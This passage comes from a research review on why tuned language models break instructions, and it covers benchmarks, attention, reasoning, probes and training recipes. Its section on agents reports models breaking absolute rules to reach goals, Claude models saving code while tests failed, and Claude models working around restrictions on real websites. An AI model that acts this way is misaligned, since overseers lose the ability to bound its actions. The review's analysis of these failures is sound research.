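A perfect match scores 0, and always answering A in the example scores 0.30. They then compared base and tuned versions of three models on five targets, such as a fair coin or an even choice among five numbers.

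| Mean distance from the target | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned models did worse on average than their base models in all three families, although tuned Llama did better on one target, the 70/30 split. But the base models had an advantage: Jang and colleagues gave them three worked examples, and the tuned models none, because base models don't reliably follow instructions alone.

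Jang and colleagues removed this difference in a further test. They used the same prompt throughout, took the change that tuning had made to each of a model's weights, and added varying amounts of it to the base model. Qwen2.5's error rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 at 125%, which is more tuning than the released model had. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern with its SFT update.

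Further training without a focus on instructions did not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base and adds a huge amount of text, had an error of only 0.17. OLMo 2's developers released a model from every stage, and the error grew from 0.24 in the base to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. These stages build on each other, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each method.

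The models still had the relevant knowledge. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o in a single call for a list of 20 answers or a table of probabilities, its average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. They suggest that rewarding a single preferred answer during training makes repeating that answer optimal. Consistent with this, GPT-4o followed the instruction "always output 5" perfectly.

Newer models vary in how badly they fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, while GPT-5.4 returned its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. Both models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Neither has a public base version to compare with, so the evidence that tuning causes the problem comes only from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

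### Rules that tuned models followed less well

Researchers have suspected since 2023 that some tuning makes models worse at following instructions. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RuLES, a test with 14 text scenarios and a program that checks each response. Some rules forbid an action, such as revealing a secret key, and others require one, such as giving a fixed reply to a certain message. The user may chat about other things, ask the model directly to break a rule, or try to trick it into breaking one. Scores run from 0 to 10.

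The official chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma scored lower than their base models. Gemma 7B's score, for instance, fell from 5.79 to 3.65. But the full results also include Tülu 2, a set of models that another group tuned from the same Llama 2 base models.

| RuLES score | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 6.11 | 5.38 | 5.53 |
| Meta's chat version | 4.33 | 4.36 | 4.59 |
| Tülu 2, SFT | 5.03 | 5.69 | 6.76 |
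| Tülu 2, SFT and DPO | 3.78 | 4.40 | 5.40 |

At 70B, scores differed by more than two points depending on the tuning method. SFT in the Tülu 2 recipe lowered the smallest model's score and raised the largest model's, while the versions with DPO scored 1.2 to 1.4 points lower at every size. Tuning also raised Qwen1.5 72B's score from 6.06 to 7.02. Mu and colleagues therefore blame particular alignment methods, especially those that focus on avoiding harmful output, rather than tuning in general.

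The base models' scores partly reflect a weakness of the test, because a model can keep a secret by failing to say anything relevant. The base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B scored a perfect 10 on prohibitions during unrelated chat but 0 on required replies. This weakness can't fully explain the decline in Llama 2 7B, though, because the rate at which it gave the required reply during unrelated chat also fell, from 48% as a base model to 14% after Meta's tuning.

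### Better tuning at the same size

Later work shows that a different training recipe can improve a model without making it larger. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) used RLVR on prompts with a median of 19 criteria each, far more than ordinary tuning data contains. This raised Qwen3 4B's pass rate on new prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% scored by a Qwen3 model about 60 times larger without this training. *SciIF* (2026) likewise reports that Qwen3 8B did better on IFEval's strict score after SFT and reinforcement learning with a checker than after SFT alone.

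The training recipe also affects how well a model does its main task when a prompt adds constraints. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models trained differently from the same base. On mathematics problems, extra constraints tended to hurt models tuned on long worked solutions more than those trained by reinforcement learning. This result is preliminary and covers one kind of task.

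Among leading models, a newer release can be worse than the one before. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could copy items such as signed web addresses exactly and use them before they expired. Across successive GPT-5 versions, the success rate rose from 23% to 71%, fell to 49%, then recovered to 75%. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to post-training that made the model too eager to please. They treat the versions as nearly equal in size, but OpenAI does not publish the sizes, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of open models.

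### Missing skills and learned habits

A model that can follow an instruction in one setting but not in another doesn't lack the skill entirely. By this standard, the short comma-free answers are a learned habit, because the same models wrote much longer comma-free answers when they could draft first. The collapse to a single answer is mostly a habit too, since the models could describe the right distribution and their base versions came closer to matching it. But the base models also did badly on the two most uneven five-way targets, so tuning made an existing weakness worse.

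Models probably also ignore requests for wrong answers or unusual formatting out of habit. *Inverse IFEval* took the best of 32 responses to each question, and four of five models scored close to 90% or higher. One lucky response in 32 is enough to score well on a question, so this result doesn't show that the models can do the task reliably.

Some habits predate instruction tuning. Lim and Lim traced the preference for number labels over letters to the base models, so tuning failed to remove the preference rather than creating it.

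Failures on exact word counts look more like a weak skill. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, models missed the target by less than one word on average, so the target evidently influenced the length of their answers. Failures to reverse a word or complete a long calculation without error belong in the same group. Even a model trained to comply more consistently will fail if it can't keep count. It may need practice at counting or a chance to draft and check its answer.

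Habits may be easier to change. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on just 475 simple examples of refusing to break a rule, and its RuLES score rose from 4.33 to 8.28. The model also became much better at resisting tricks that were not in the training data. But the examples closely resembled part of the test, so the gain doesn't show that the model would follow rules it had never seen.

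## Why do models break instructions they can understand?

Models fail some instructions because they lack a skill, such as counting their own words. But they can also fail instructions they have the skill to follow. A model might pick out the right answer but give its number when told to give its letter, or keep to a format in one part of its output and ignore it in another. Researchers have suggested several causes for failures like these: habits from pretraining, competition for the model's attention, reasoning that drifts away from the constraint, internal signals with too little effect on the output, and goals that conflict with the rule. More than one may contribute to the same failure.

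Much of the evidence is correlational, meaning that failures tend to appear alongside the suspected cause. To show that something causes failures, researchers have to change it and find that compliance changes too.

### Habits from pretraining

Pretraining biases a model toward some continuations, and an instruction has to outweigh that bias. Suppose the bias makes a number 20 times as likely as a letter after a multiple-choice question, and the instruction to give a letter cuts that ratio by a factor of ten. A number is still twice as likely. Lim and Lim had their models output the most likely token every time, so a bias only slightly stronger than the instruction would have produced a number on every question. This may help explain why some of their models almost always gave valid letters and others almost never did.

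Lim and Lim compared five tuned models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro to find out where the preference for numbers comes from. They report how much tuning changed each score, so the base model's score is the tuned model's score minus that change.

| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%), base → tuned | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.3 → 1.0 | 12.7 → 13.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
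| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.6 → 4.6 | 20.6 → 25.4 | 0.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38.6 → 52.5 | 47.8 → 48.8 | 14.5 → 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 → 8.4 | 31.2 → 39.4 | 0.8 → 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19.0 → 27.0 | 29.8 → 29.7 | 15.7 → 22.5 |

All five base models scored highest with number labels, so the preference existed before instruction tuning. Tuning removed most of the gap between label styles in Qwen2.5 14B, halved it in Mistral 7B and widened it in the other three. When the prompt included three worked examples, tuning narrowed the gap in three of the five models.

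The comparison shows when the habit arose but not what caused it. Finding the cause would require training two base models on text with different mixes of labels. Exact matching may also lower base models' scores, because they tend to keep writing after they have answered, although this should affect all three label styles.

A habit can also attach to the task itself. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave tuned Qwen3.5 models the same questions with a normal instruction and with one that goes against the usual task. The second instruction asked for a wrong option, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They then calculated this failure rate:

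$$\text{failure rate} = P(\hat{y}^{\,\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\,\text{s}} = y)$$

Here *y* is the right answer, and ŷˢ and ŷⁿˢ are the model's answers to the standard and non-standard instructions. If a model gets 80 questions right when asked normally, and still gives the right answer to 60 of them when told not to, its failure rate is 75%. Questions the model gets wrong when asked normally don't count.

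| Failure rate (%) | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, wrong option | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| School science, wrong option | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Film reviews, opposite sentiment | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Arithmetic (MultiArith), double the answer | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The smallest models mostly kept doing the usual task. The 0.8B model judged the sentiment of financial news correctly 93% of the time, and in 98% of those cases it gave the same label when told to give the opposite. The 27B model nearly always obeyed, except on one set of arithmetic problems, where it did worse than the 9B model. The 0.8B model's arithmetic figure is unreliable because it solved only about 16 of the 180 problems under the normal instruction.

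Farajidizaji and Raina caution that their failure rate shows when models fail but not why. The small models may have followed habit, or they may have been unable to do what the instruction required. They ran with reasoning switched off, and on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks the researchers checked only which permitted label the model rated highest as its first token. To obey, a model had to work out the right answer and then avoid it, without writing anything down.

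Wording also had a large effect on failure rates. Each instruction came in three versions, and on financial news the 9B model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across them. So the model must have mostly followed one version and mostly ignored another, whereas a model that didn't know how to reverse a label would have failed on all three.

Nor does size alone cure the problem, since the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1 also failed to give wrong answers on request in *Inverse IFEval*.

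An experiment on FLAN-T5, an older family of small Google models, gives causal evidence that memorised text competes with instructions. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) uses a test called MemoTrap, which sets an instruction against a phrase the model has probably memorised. For example, a prompt might ask the model to finish "better late than" with a word other than "never". The experimenters shifted the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, in a direction associated with compliance. This greatly improved performance at every model size and nearly solved the test for FLAN-T5-Large. It worked best in the middle layers, apparently because the response was already determined in later layers.

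### Competition for attention

Nearly all these models are transformers. When a transformer produces a token, many components called attention heads work in parallel, each giving every earlier token a weight that determines how much it influences the result. Each head's weights add up to 1, so more weight on one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest. A two-line instruction followed by ten pages of documents may therefore get very little weight.

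*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) suggests that this happens in business assistants. The researchers gave each of 13 models 600 customer queries, with passages from a knowledge base and rules on scope, format, tone and procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted the violations, which ranged from 660 for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about 1.1 to 2.2 per query.

Models with similar accuracy could differ widely in compliance. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini answered 87% and 86% of queries correctly, but the smaller model broke the rules 1,077 times and the larger one 782 times. Trouble understanding the questions can't easily explain that difference. Tripathi and colleagues conjecture that competition for attention is responsible, but they didn't test this by varying the length of the passages. Another limitation is that Claude Sonnet 4, which came third, judged its own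 responses.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, tested the idea by intervening. Their method, SpotLight, measures the share of attention that goes to the instructions as the model produces each token. If the share ψ is below a target, SpotLight multiplies the weight of every instruction token by the target divided by the current share, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The new share is

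$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{1 - \psi_{\text{current}} + \psi_{\text{target}}}$$

With a target of 10%, instructions that had 2% of the attention would end up with about 9.3%. Instructions that already had 10% or more would keep their share.

In one example, Qwen2.5 7B discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum although its prompt ruled out talking about investments. Its attention to the instructions was low, and with SpotLight it complied. Across seven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, SpotLight raised strict success on IFEval (with the loose checker) by 5 to 11 points. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by 18.2% from the first turn to the last without SpotLight, and by 9.3% with it. Setting the target too high made the output incoherent.

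This is causal evidence that more attention to an instruction can improve compliance, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Venkateswaran and Contractor report an average gain of 26% in strict success, but the gain calculated from the scores they list is about 18%. Their starting scores are also unusually low. Without SpotLight, Llama 3.1 70B met 57% of individual constraints, whereas Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, measured 86% for the same model on the same benchmark. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another language model rewrite the IFEval prompts to separate the constraints from the task. If the rewriting made the constraints easier to miss, part of SpotLight's gain only offsets that effect.

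Focusing on constraints may make a model worse at the task itself. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* takes problems that a model has already solved, turns five features of each correct answer, such as its length or method, into constraints, and gives the model the same problems with those constraints added. The model's first answer already met all five constraints. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved only 85% of the questions that require combining facts from several documents, and GPT-4.1-mini solved only 51% of the coding problems.

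Some of that loss has nothing to do with constraints, because a model that solves a problem once won't necessarily solve it again. Six models re-solved 93% to 98% of mathematics problems when a paraphrase only made the question longer, and 87% to 91% when the question came with constraints. The models paid more attention to the constraints in failed attempts than in successful ones. This fits the idea of a limited budget, but it is a correlation, and a model may attend more to the constraints because it is already struggling with the problem.

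Attending to an instruction does not guarantee that a model will follow it, either. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images and written commands. When a robot failed at a task, the experimenters added a correction to its instructions. The correction received between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the original instruction, depending on the model. It did not clearly work better than an inverted version of itself in any model, even where the two received about equal attention. The suggested explanation is that the training data gives models little practice at doing the same task in different ways depending on the instruction.

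### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now reason at length before they answer. This lets them plan for constraints, which might help, but it also puts a long stretch of text about the task between the instruction and the answer.

Li and colleagues told models to think step by step before responding, and compared the results with direct answers. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models met fewer constraints when they reasoned first. On ComplexBench, which combines constraints that depend on one another, all 14 did. The table shows six of the models on IFEval. The last column gives results when the model reasoned and answered, then reviewed its work and revised the answer if it found a problem.

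| Constraints met on IFEval (%) | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Reasoning, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 34.9 |

Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 examples to see what had gone wrong. Often the model's reasoning covered the content but left out a simple requirement, such as a word limit. In other cases it led the model to add something meant to help, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

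They also found cases where reasoning helped, mostly with formats and unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. In one prompt, the model had to repeat a request for the name of a fashion company before responding to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not repeat the request when it answered directly, but did when it reasoned first.

To look for a mechanism, Li and colleagues measured the average attention per constraint token while the model wrote its answer:

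$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

*C* is the set of prompt tokens that state constraints, and *a* is the attention that token *j* receives in layer *l* at step *t*, averaged over the heads. Attention to the constraint tokens was usually lower after reasoning than without it.

Some of that drop would happen whatever the reasoning was about, because the model's attention is spread over more tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens, each would get 1%, and after 300 more tokens of reasoning each would get 0.25%. More tellingly, attention fell further when reasoning hurt compliance than when it helped. Longer reasoning did not tend to hurt more than shorter reasoning, so dilution is probably not the whole explanation. But Li and colleagues didn't change the attention to see whether compliance recovered, and their main figures come from a model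 with only 1.5 billion parameters.

Models follow instructions even less often within their reasoning. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with one rule for how to write the reasoning, such as using a certain language, all capitals or JSON, avoiding commas, keeping to a word limit or ending with a fixed phrase. On average, the models followed the rule 15.6% of the time. When the same rule applied instead to a worked explanation requested in the visible answer, they followed it 57.3% of the time.

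The models could evidently follow many of these rules. None of the six ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or entirely in capitals, though gpt-oss-120b produced JSON in the visible answer 75% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, so a model can control some features of its reasoning.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that training causes these failures, because reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards the final answer and places little weight on how the model reaches it. They didn't compare training methods, so this remains a hypothesis. Models also complied less on the sets of questions they answered less accurately, with an average correlation of 0.78 between accuracy and compliance. We would expect this if working on the problem interferes with following the rule, but each model's correlation is based on only five sets of questions.

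*ReasonIF* tests whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, while *When Thinking Fails* tests whether their final answers follow instructions. A model can ignore a rule about its reasoning and still meet every constraint on its answer, which is all most users need.

In Tripathi and colleagues' business test, reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's rule violations by 9%, from 1,202 to 1,094. But their results don't support their conclusion that reasoning models consistently follow instructions better. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, neither of which used reasoning, had fewer violations than o4-mini and far fewer than DeepSeek-R1.

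How a model uses reasoning seems to matter more than whether it reasons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B, planning an answer lowered compliance, while reviewing a finished one raised it above the level of a direct answer. The 1B model got worse when it reviewed its answers, perhaps because it couldn't reliably spot its own mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4 points when it reasoned first, so doing this may cause little harm in stronger models, which have had much more training in how to reason.

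### A signal inside the model

A model might register an instruction internally and still fail to follow it. To test this, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its activations.

*Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) found that a probe could predict whether a model would follow an instruction, even on tasks the probe had not been trained on, but not for new types of instruction. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with success raised compliance by 2 to 6 points.

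The increase is causal evidence, since Heo and colleagues changed the activations and the output changed. But it is small and comes from small, older models. A signal that predicts failure may also reflect something about the prompt, such as its wording, rather than the model recognising that it is about to fail. Wording affected compliance in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) looked for a general signal of compliance across nine tasks and found little sign of one. The tasks included writing a set number of words, producing JSON, avoiding a word and keeping a formal tone. For each of three models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a separate probe for each task and one general probe for all nine. The general probe's accuracy was 4 to 8 points below the average of the separate probes. Probes trained on one task also did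 poorly on most others, except where the tasks required similar skills.

They conclude that models follow instructions by combining many separate skills, with no universal mechanism for checking constraints. In support of this, the probes began to work at different layers. Probes for character counts, word counts and JSON were over 90% accurate in the first few layers, while those for tone and topic did best in later ones.

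Rocchetti and Ferrara also report that probes did no better than chance before the model began its response, but were 85% to 95% accurate during it. They take this as a sign that models monitor constraints as they write and don't plan for them. The results may not support this conclusion, because the correct and incorrect responses appear to have come from prepared datasets. If so, nothing in the activations before the response could show which kind would follow, even in a model that plans carefully. A probe that works during the response might also just detect that the text so far has too many words, even if the model doesn't use that information.

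Their study includes a test they call causal, which removes the information that one task's probe relies on and checks whether the other probes still work. They mostly did, but this measures how the probes depend on each other, not whether the model would have followed the instruction.

Other methods act on the model's behaviour directly, as Heo and colleagues did. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) improves compliance by changing activations while the model writes. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) adjusts the strength of the change at every step to avoid making the text worse.

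*SAIF* (2025) breaks activations down into interpretable features and finds that several have to change together, each by the right amount, for the model to follow even simple instructions, such as to translate or summarise. On complex tasks, the adjusted model sometimes follows only part of the instruction. The successes show that at least some failures don't come from missing skills, because adjusting a few directions in a network can't teach it much. They don't show what share of ordinary failures are of this kind.

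### When a rule gets in the way of a goal

Agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task, may face a rule that makes the task slower or impossible. *I Tested LLM Agents on Simple Safety Rules*, a forum post based on a 2025 workshop paper, describes a small experiment with such rules. Six models, most of them small and fast, had to reach a green square in a simulated room with a six-by-six grid. The prompt also contained one rule, labeled as absolute and more important than any task: never step on a red tile, never pick up the blue key, or always pick up the yellow ball before opening a door. In half the scenarios, the model could reach the green square only by breaking the rule.

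In *I Tested LLM Agents on Simple Safety Rules*, o4-mini never broke a rule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning, followed the rules in 96.7% of trials. Llama 4 Scout followed them in 75% and the more capable Llama 4 Maverick in 68.3%. Maverick seems to have broken the rules more often than Scout because it was better at handling objects, including the forbidden ones.

Many agents left the blue key alone because they couldn't work out how to pick up anything, so a high obedience score didn't always mean that the rule had influenced the model.

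The rules also made the models worse at the task when they could have completed it without breaking the rules. In a scenario with a simple detour around the red tiles, success at reaching the green square fell from 80% without the rule to 14% with it. The rule clearly caused this drop, since the same scenario was run with and without it. It is less certain that the goal caused the rule-breaking. Every trial had the same goal, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would have stepped on a red tile without one. Each condition also had only ten trials per model.

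A reader of the post reports telling Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in increasingly forceful terms, to save changes to a codebase only once every test passed. The models kept saving changes while tests were failing, once writing that they were "down to only 22 failures from 84". This is one person's account, but the quoted message shows that the model had detected the failures.

Stronger models have done similar things outside of games. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. These incidents weren't a controlled experiment, so we can't separate the effect of pursuing the goal from other causes, such as misunderstanding what the restriction covered.

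### What practice on single instructions could change

Atomic training is most promising for fixing habits about labels and formats. These failures often involve a single wrong token, which a training example can correct directly, and ordinary tuning already closed most of the gap between label styles in Qwen2.5 14B.

Training can also make models follow rules more often while reasoning, but it can lower their accuracy. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 238 examples of reasoning that followed a single rule. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. Compliance with the rule to reason in capitals rose from 0% to 35%, but compliance with the rule to reason in JSON reached only 9%. With another 715 examples, overall compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

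Atomic training is less likely to help when a model overlooks an instruction in a long prompt. A short prompt with a single instruction contains little else, so a model can do well on thousands of them without learning to pick out a rule from ten pages of documents. The training data would probably need to include long documents like these. Similarly, a model that loses track of a constraint while reasoning needs practice at reasoning and then checking its answer against the constraint, which short examples with direct responses don't provide.

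If Rocchetti and Ferrara are right that models use separate skills for separate constraints, training models to meet word counts should do little to help them follow instructions about tone, and the training set would have to cover many types of instruction. Heo and colleagues' probe failed on new types of instruction, which also suggests that the skills are separate.

Atomic training seems least able to prevent failures caused by a conflict between an instruction and a goal. When an instruction appears on its own, the model never has to give up part of a task to obey it. In its work on an "instruction hierarchy", which the forum post discusses, OpenAI instead trains models to prioritise instructions from trusted sources when they conflict with others.

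## Does training on single constraints help with combined ones?

If a model becomes more reliable on each constraint, the compounding rule predicts that it will also meet several at once more often. In *From Complex to Simple*, He and colleagues tested this by further training two chat models on either atomic or compositional data, then giving them instructions with one to five constraints.

### One constraint per example or several

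The instructions came from IFEval and from FollowBench, a benchmark whose five levels correspond to the number of constraints. The atomic training set had IFEval prompts with one constraint and FollowBench instructions with one or two. The compositional set had IFEval prompts with two or three constraints and FollowBench instructions with four or five. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. IFEval's programs checked the answers to IFEval prompts, and GPT-3.5 itself checked the answers to FollowBench instructions. He and colleagues kept only the answers that passed the check for every constraint, then mixed each set with 10,000 general conversations to limit forgetting.

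| Strict success on FollowBench (%) | 1 constraint | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, no further training | 39.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 30.9 | 19.1 | 34.21 |
| Vicuna 7B, atomic | 39.2 | 39.5 | 42.1 | 30.2 | 17.0 | 33.59 |
| Vicuna 7B, compositional | 39.4 | 55.9 | 47.5 | 22.3 | 16.7 | 36.35 |
| LLaMA2 13B, no further training | 33.1 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 32.61 |
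| LLaMA2 13B, atomic | 39.0 | 39.8 | 36.6 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 30.19 |
| LLaMA2 13B, compositional | 37.0 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 33.64 |

On average, compositional training helped both models a little and atomic training made both slightly worse. Atomic training raised LLaMA2's score on one constraint by almost 6 points but lowered it at every other level, as we would expect if practice on single constraints doesn't transfer. Vicuna doesn't fit this pattern, because atomic training did not improve its score on one constraint but raised it by almost 5 points on three.

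Compositional training did not help models follow instructions with four constraints, although the training set contained many of them. Vicuna's score on these instructions fell by almost 9 points. He et al. suggest this is partly because the test set consists of instructions left over after filtering, so the models were trained on long instructions that GPT-3.5 could follow and tested on ones it couldn't.

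The differences are also small for a test of 351 instructions. With that many instructions, a score of about one third has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so chance could easily produce the gaps of 2.8 and 3.5 points between the compositional and atomic averages. On IFEval, the differences are only a few prompts. Of the 357 test prompts used, LLaMA2 met every constraint in 92 without further training, 94 after atomic training and 93 after compositional training. For Vicuna, the counts were 96, 97 and 103, in the same order.

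Neither kind of training had much chance to change the models. Each set had about 258 examples, or 2.5% of the training mix, according to the counts in the paper's appendix. The atomic set contained about 310 constraints and the compositional set at least 925, so the compositional models trained on about three times as many. The FollowBench results also list the compositional Vicuna as version 1.3 and the other two Vicuna models as version 1.5. This may be a typo, since the IFEval results list all three as 1.5. If it isn't, the Vicuna comparison mixes two different starting models.

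The experiment by He and colleagues therefore gives no evidence that atomic training helps with combined constraints, but it is too small to rule out a benefit. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

### Correcting one constraint at a time

He and colleagues then built a larger training set of combined constraints. They wrote 1,467 instructions, most with three to five constraints of the kinds in IFEval, and had LLaMA2 13B answer them. IFEval's programs identified which constraints each answer broke, and GPT-3.5 then fixed these one at a time, changing as little as possible. For instance, if an answer ended with "Do you agree?" and the instruction required a different closing sentence, GPT-3.5 was to replace only that sentence.

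Correcting LLaMA2's answers produced better results than asking GPT-3.5 to write answers from scratch. LLaMA2's original answers met every constraint 6.4% of the time, GPT-3.5's 21.5% and the corrected ones 35.0%. Almost two thirds of the corrected answers still broke at least one constraint, perhaps because fixing one violation can cause another. For example, adding a closing sentence with a capital letter would spoil an answer that had to be in lower case.

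The method also uses the unfinished versions. An answer that fails three constraints goes through four versions, and the model learns to prefer the last to each of the earlier three. He et al. used DPO for this and added ordinary SFT on the final version, because a model trained with DPO alone just repeated the constraints meaninglessly.

| LLaMA2 13B, strict success (%) | No further training | SFT on GPT-3.5's answers | SFT on corrected answers | DPO and SFT on corrections |
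|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 1 to 3 constraints | 29.9 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| New instructions, 3 to 5 | 9.5 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 19.0 |
| New instructions, 6 or 7 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The improvement carried over to longer lists of constraints than those in the training data. Per-constraint success rose by about 13 points both on instructions with three to five constraints and on those with six or seven. The compounding argument depends on this kind of gain, but the model achieved it by training on combinations. He and colleagues did not train a matching model on 1,467 single-constraint instructions for comparison. Mistral 7B, a stronger starting model, gained only 3 points on IFEval, compared with 18 for LLaMA2.

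The gain mostly did not extend to unfamiliar constraints. On FollowBench, whose constraints are almost entirely different from those in the training data, LLaMA2's overall score went from 42.0% to 42.8%. Its score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% on instructions that mix several kinds of constraint but fell from 84.0% to 77.3% on those with only style constraints. The training data also mixed different kinds of constraint, so the model may have learned something about handling them together, even though it didn't get better at each new one.

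### Chains of tasks

An instruction can also combine several tasks, such as explaining how Julius Caesar died and then describing the consequences. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built training data of this kind from 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset. They used a language model to either split each task in two, add another before or after it, or leave it unchanged. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the result.

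They also split the chains back into 98,000 single tasks and trained another copy of the model on those. The two training sets have the same content and differ only in whether the tasks appear together. The comparison by He and colleagues could not isolate that difference.

| Llama 3 8B, trained on | Chained tasks (SeqEval), win rate (%) | Translate, reason, then answer (MGSM), accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
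| Original single tasks | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Chains split into single tasks | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Chains laid out as conversations | 30.5 | 19.3 |
| Chains | 50.3 | 32.9 |

SeqEval is Hu and colleagues' own benchmark of chained tasks, on which GPT-4-Turbo compares each response with one from GPT-3.5. The original Alpaca data also consists of single tasks, and the model trained on it scored 46.3%, so the lack of chains can't explain why the model trained on split chains scored only 11.9%. The 38-point gap between whole and split chains is therefore not strong evidence against atomic training. Splitting the chains may have produced very short answers, or tasks that make little sense without the previous one. The 4-point advantage of chains over the original data is a safer estimate of the benefit of training on chains, and it was about 5 points when Hu and colleagues matched the length of the training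 examples.

On MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages, the model had to translate each problem, reason through it and then answer. Training on either kind of single-task data gave about the same result, and training on chained tasks doubled it.

Training on chains seems to teach models to check for a second task, which examples with one task can't teach. Hu and colleagues told models to repeat a question and then answer it, and people counted how often the models did both. Llama 3 8B did both for 27 of 100 questions after training on the original Alpaca data and for 95 after training on chains. Repeating a question takes almost no skill, so the Alpaca-trained model was mostly failing to notice or act on part of the request.

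The training chains had about two tasks on average (98,000 divided by 52,000), but the advantage over ordinary tuning increased as the test chains grew from two tasks to five.

### Pairs of constraints in dialogue

The best evidence for atomic training comes from *CESAR* (Aksu, Hazarika and colleagues, 2023), a system that automatically combines dialogue tasks into harder ones. A typical combined task is to write the next line of a conversation so that it starts with a given phrase and includes certain keywords.

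A preliminary experiment compared two copies of Flan-T5-XL trained on four constraints. One was trained on each constraint separately and the other on a mixture of single and combined constraints, with the same number of examples and training steps. The copy trained on the mixture did better on combined constraints at every training set size, and also did better on single constraints.

A later experiment with the same model found much smaller differences. All three versions in the table were trained on four single tasks: starting with a phrase, using keywords, keeping to a length and editing a response. Two were also trained on three pairs of tasks, one with the pairs joined by "and" and the other with them in CESAR's structured format.

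| Both constraints met (%) | Single tasks only | Plus pairs, joined with "and" | Plus pairs, CESAR format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase and keywords (practised) | 73.9 | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| Keywords and length (practised) | 43.8 | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| Opening phrase and length (practised) | 50.3 | 52.1 | 54.4 |
| Opening and closing phrase (new) | 54.2 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Closing phrase and keywords (new) | 36.1 | 35.2 | 31.9 |
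| Closing phrase and length (new) | 20.1 | 20.4 | 21.8 |

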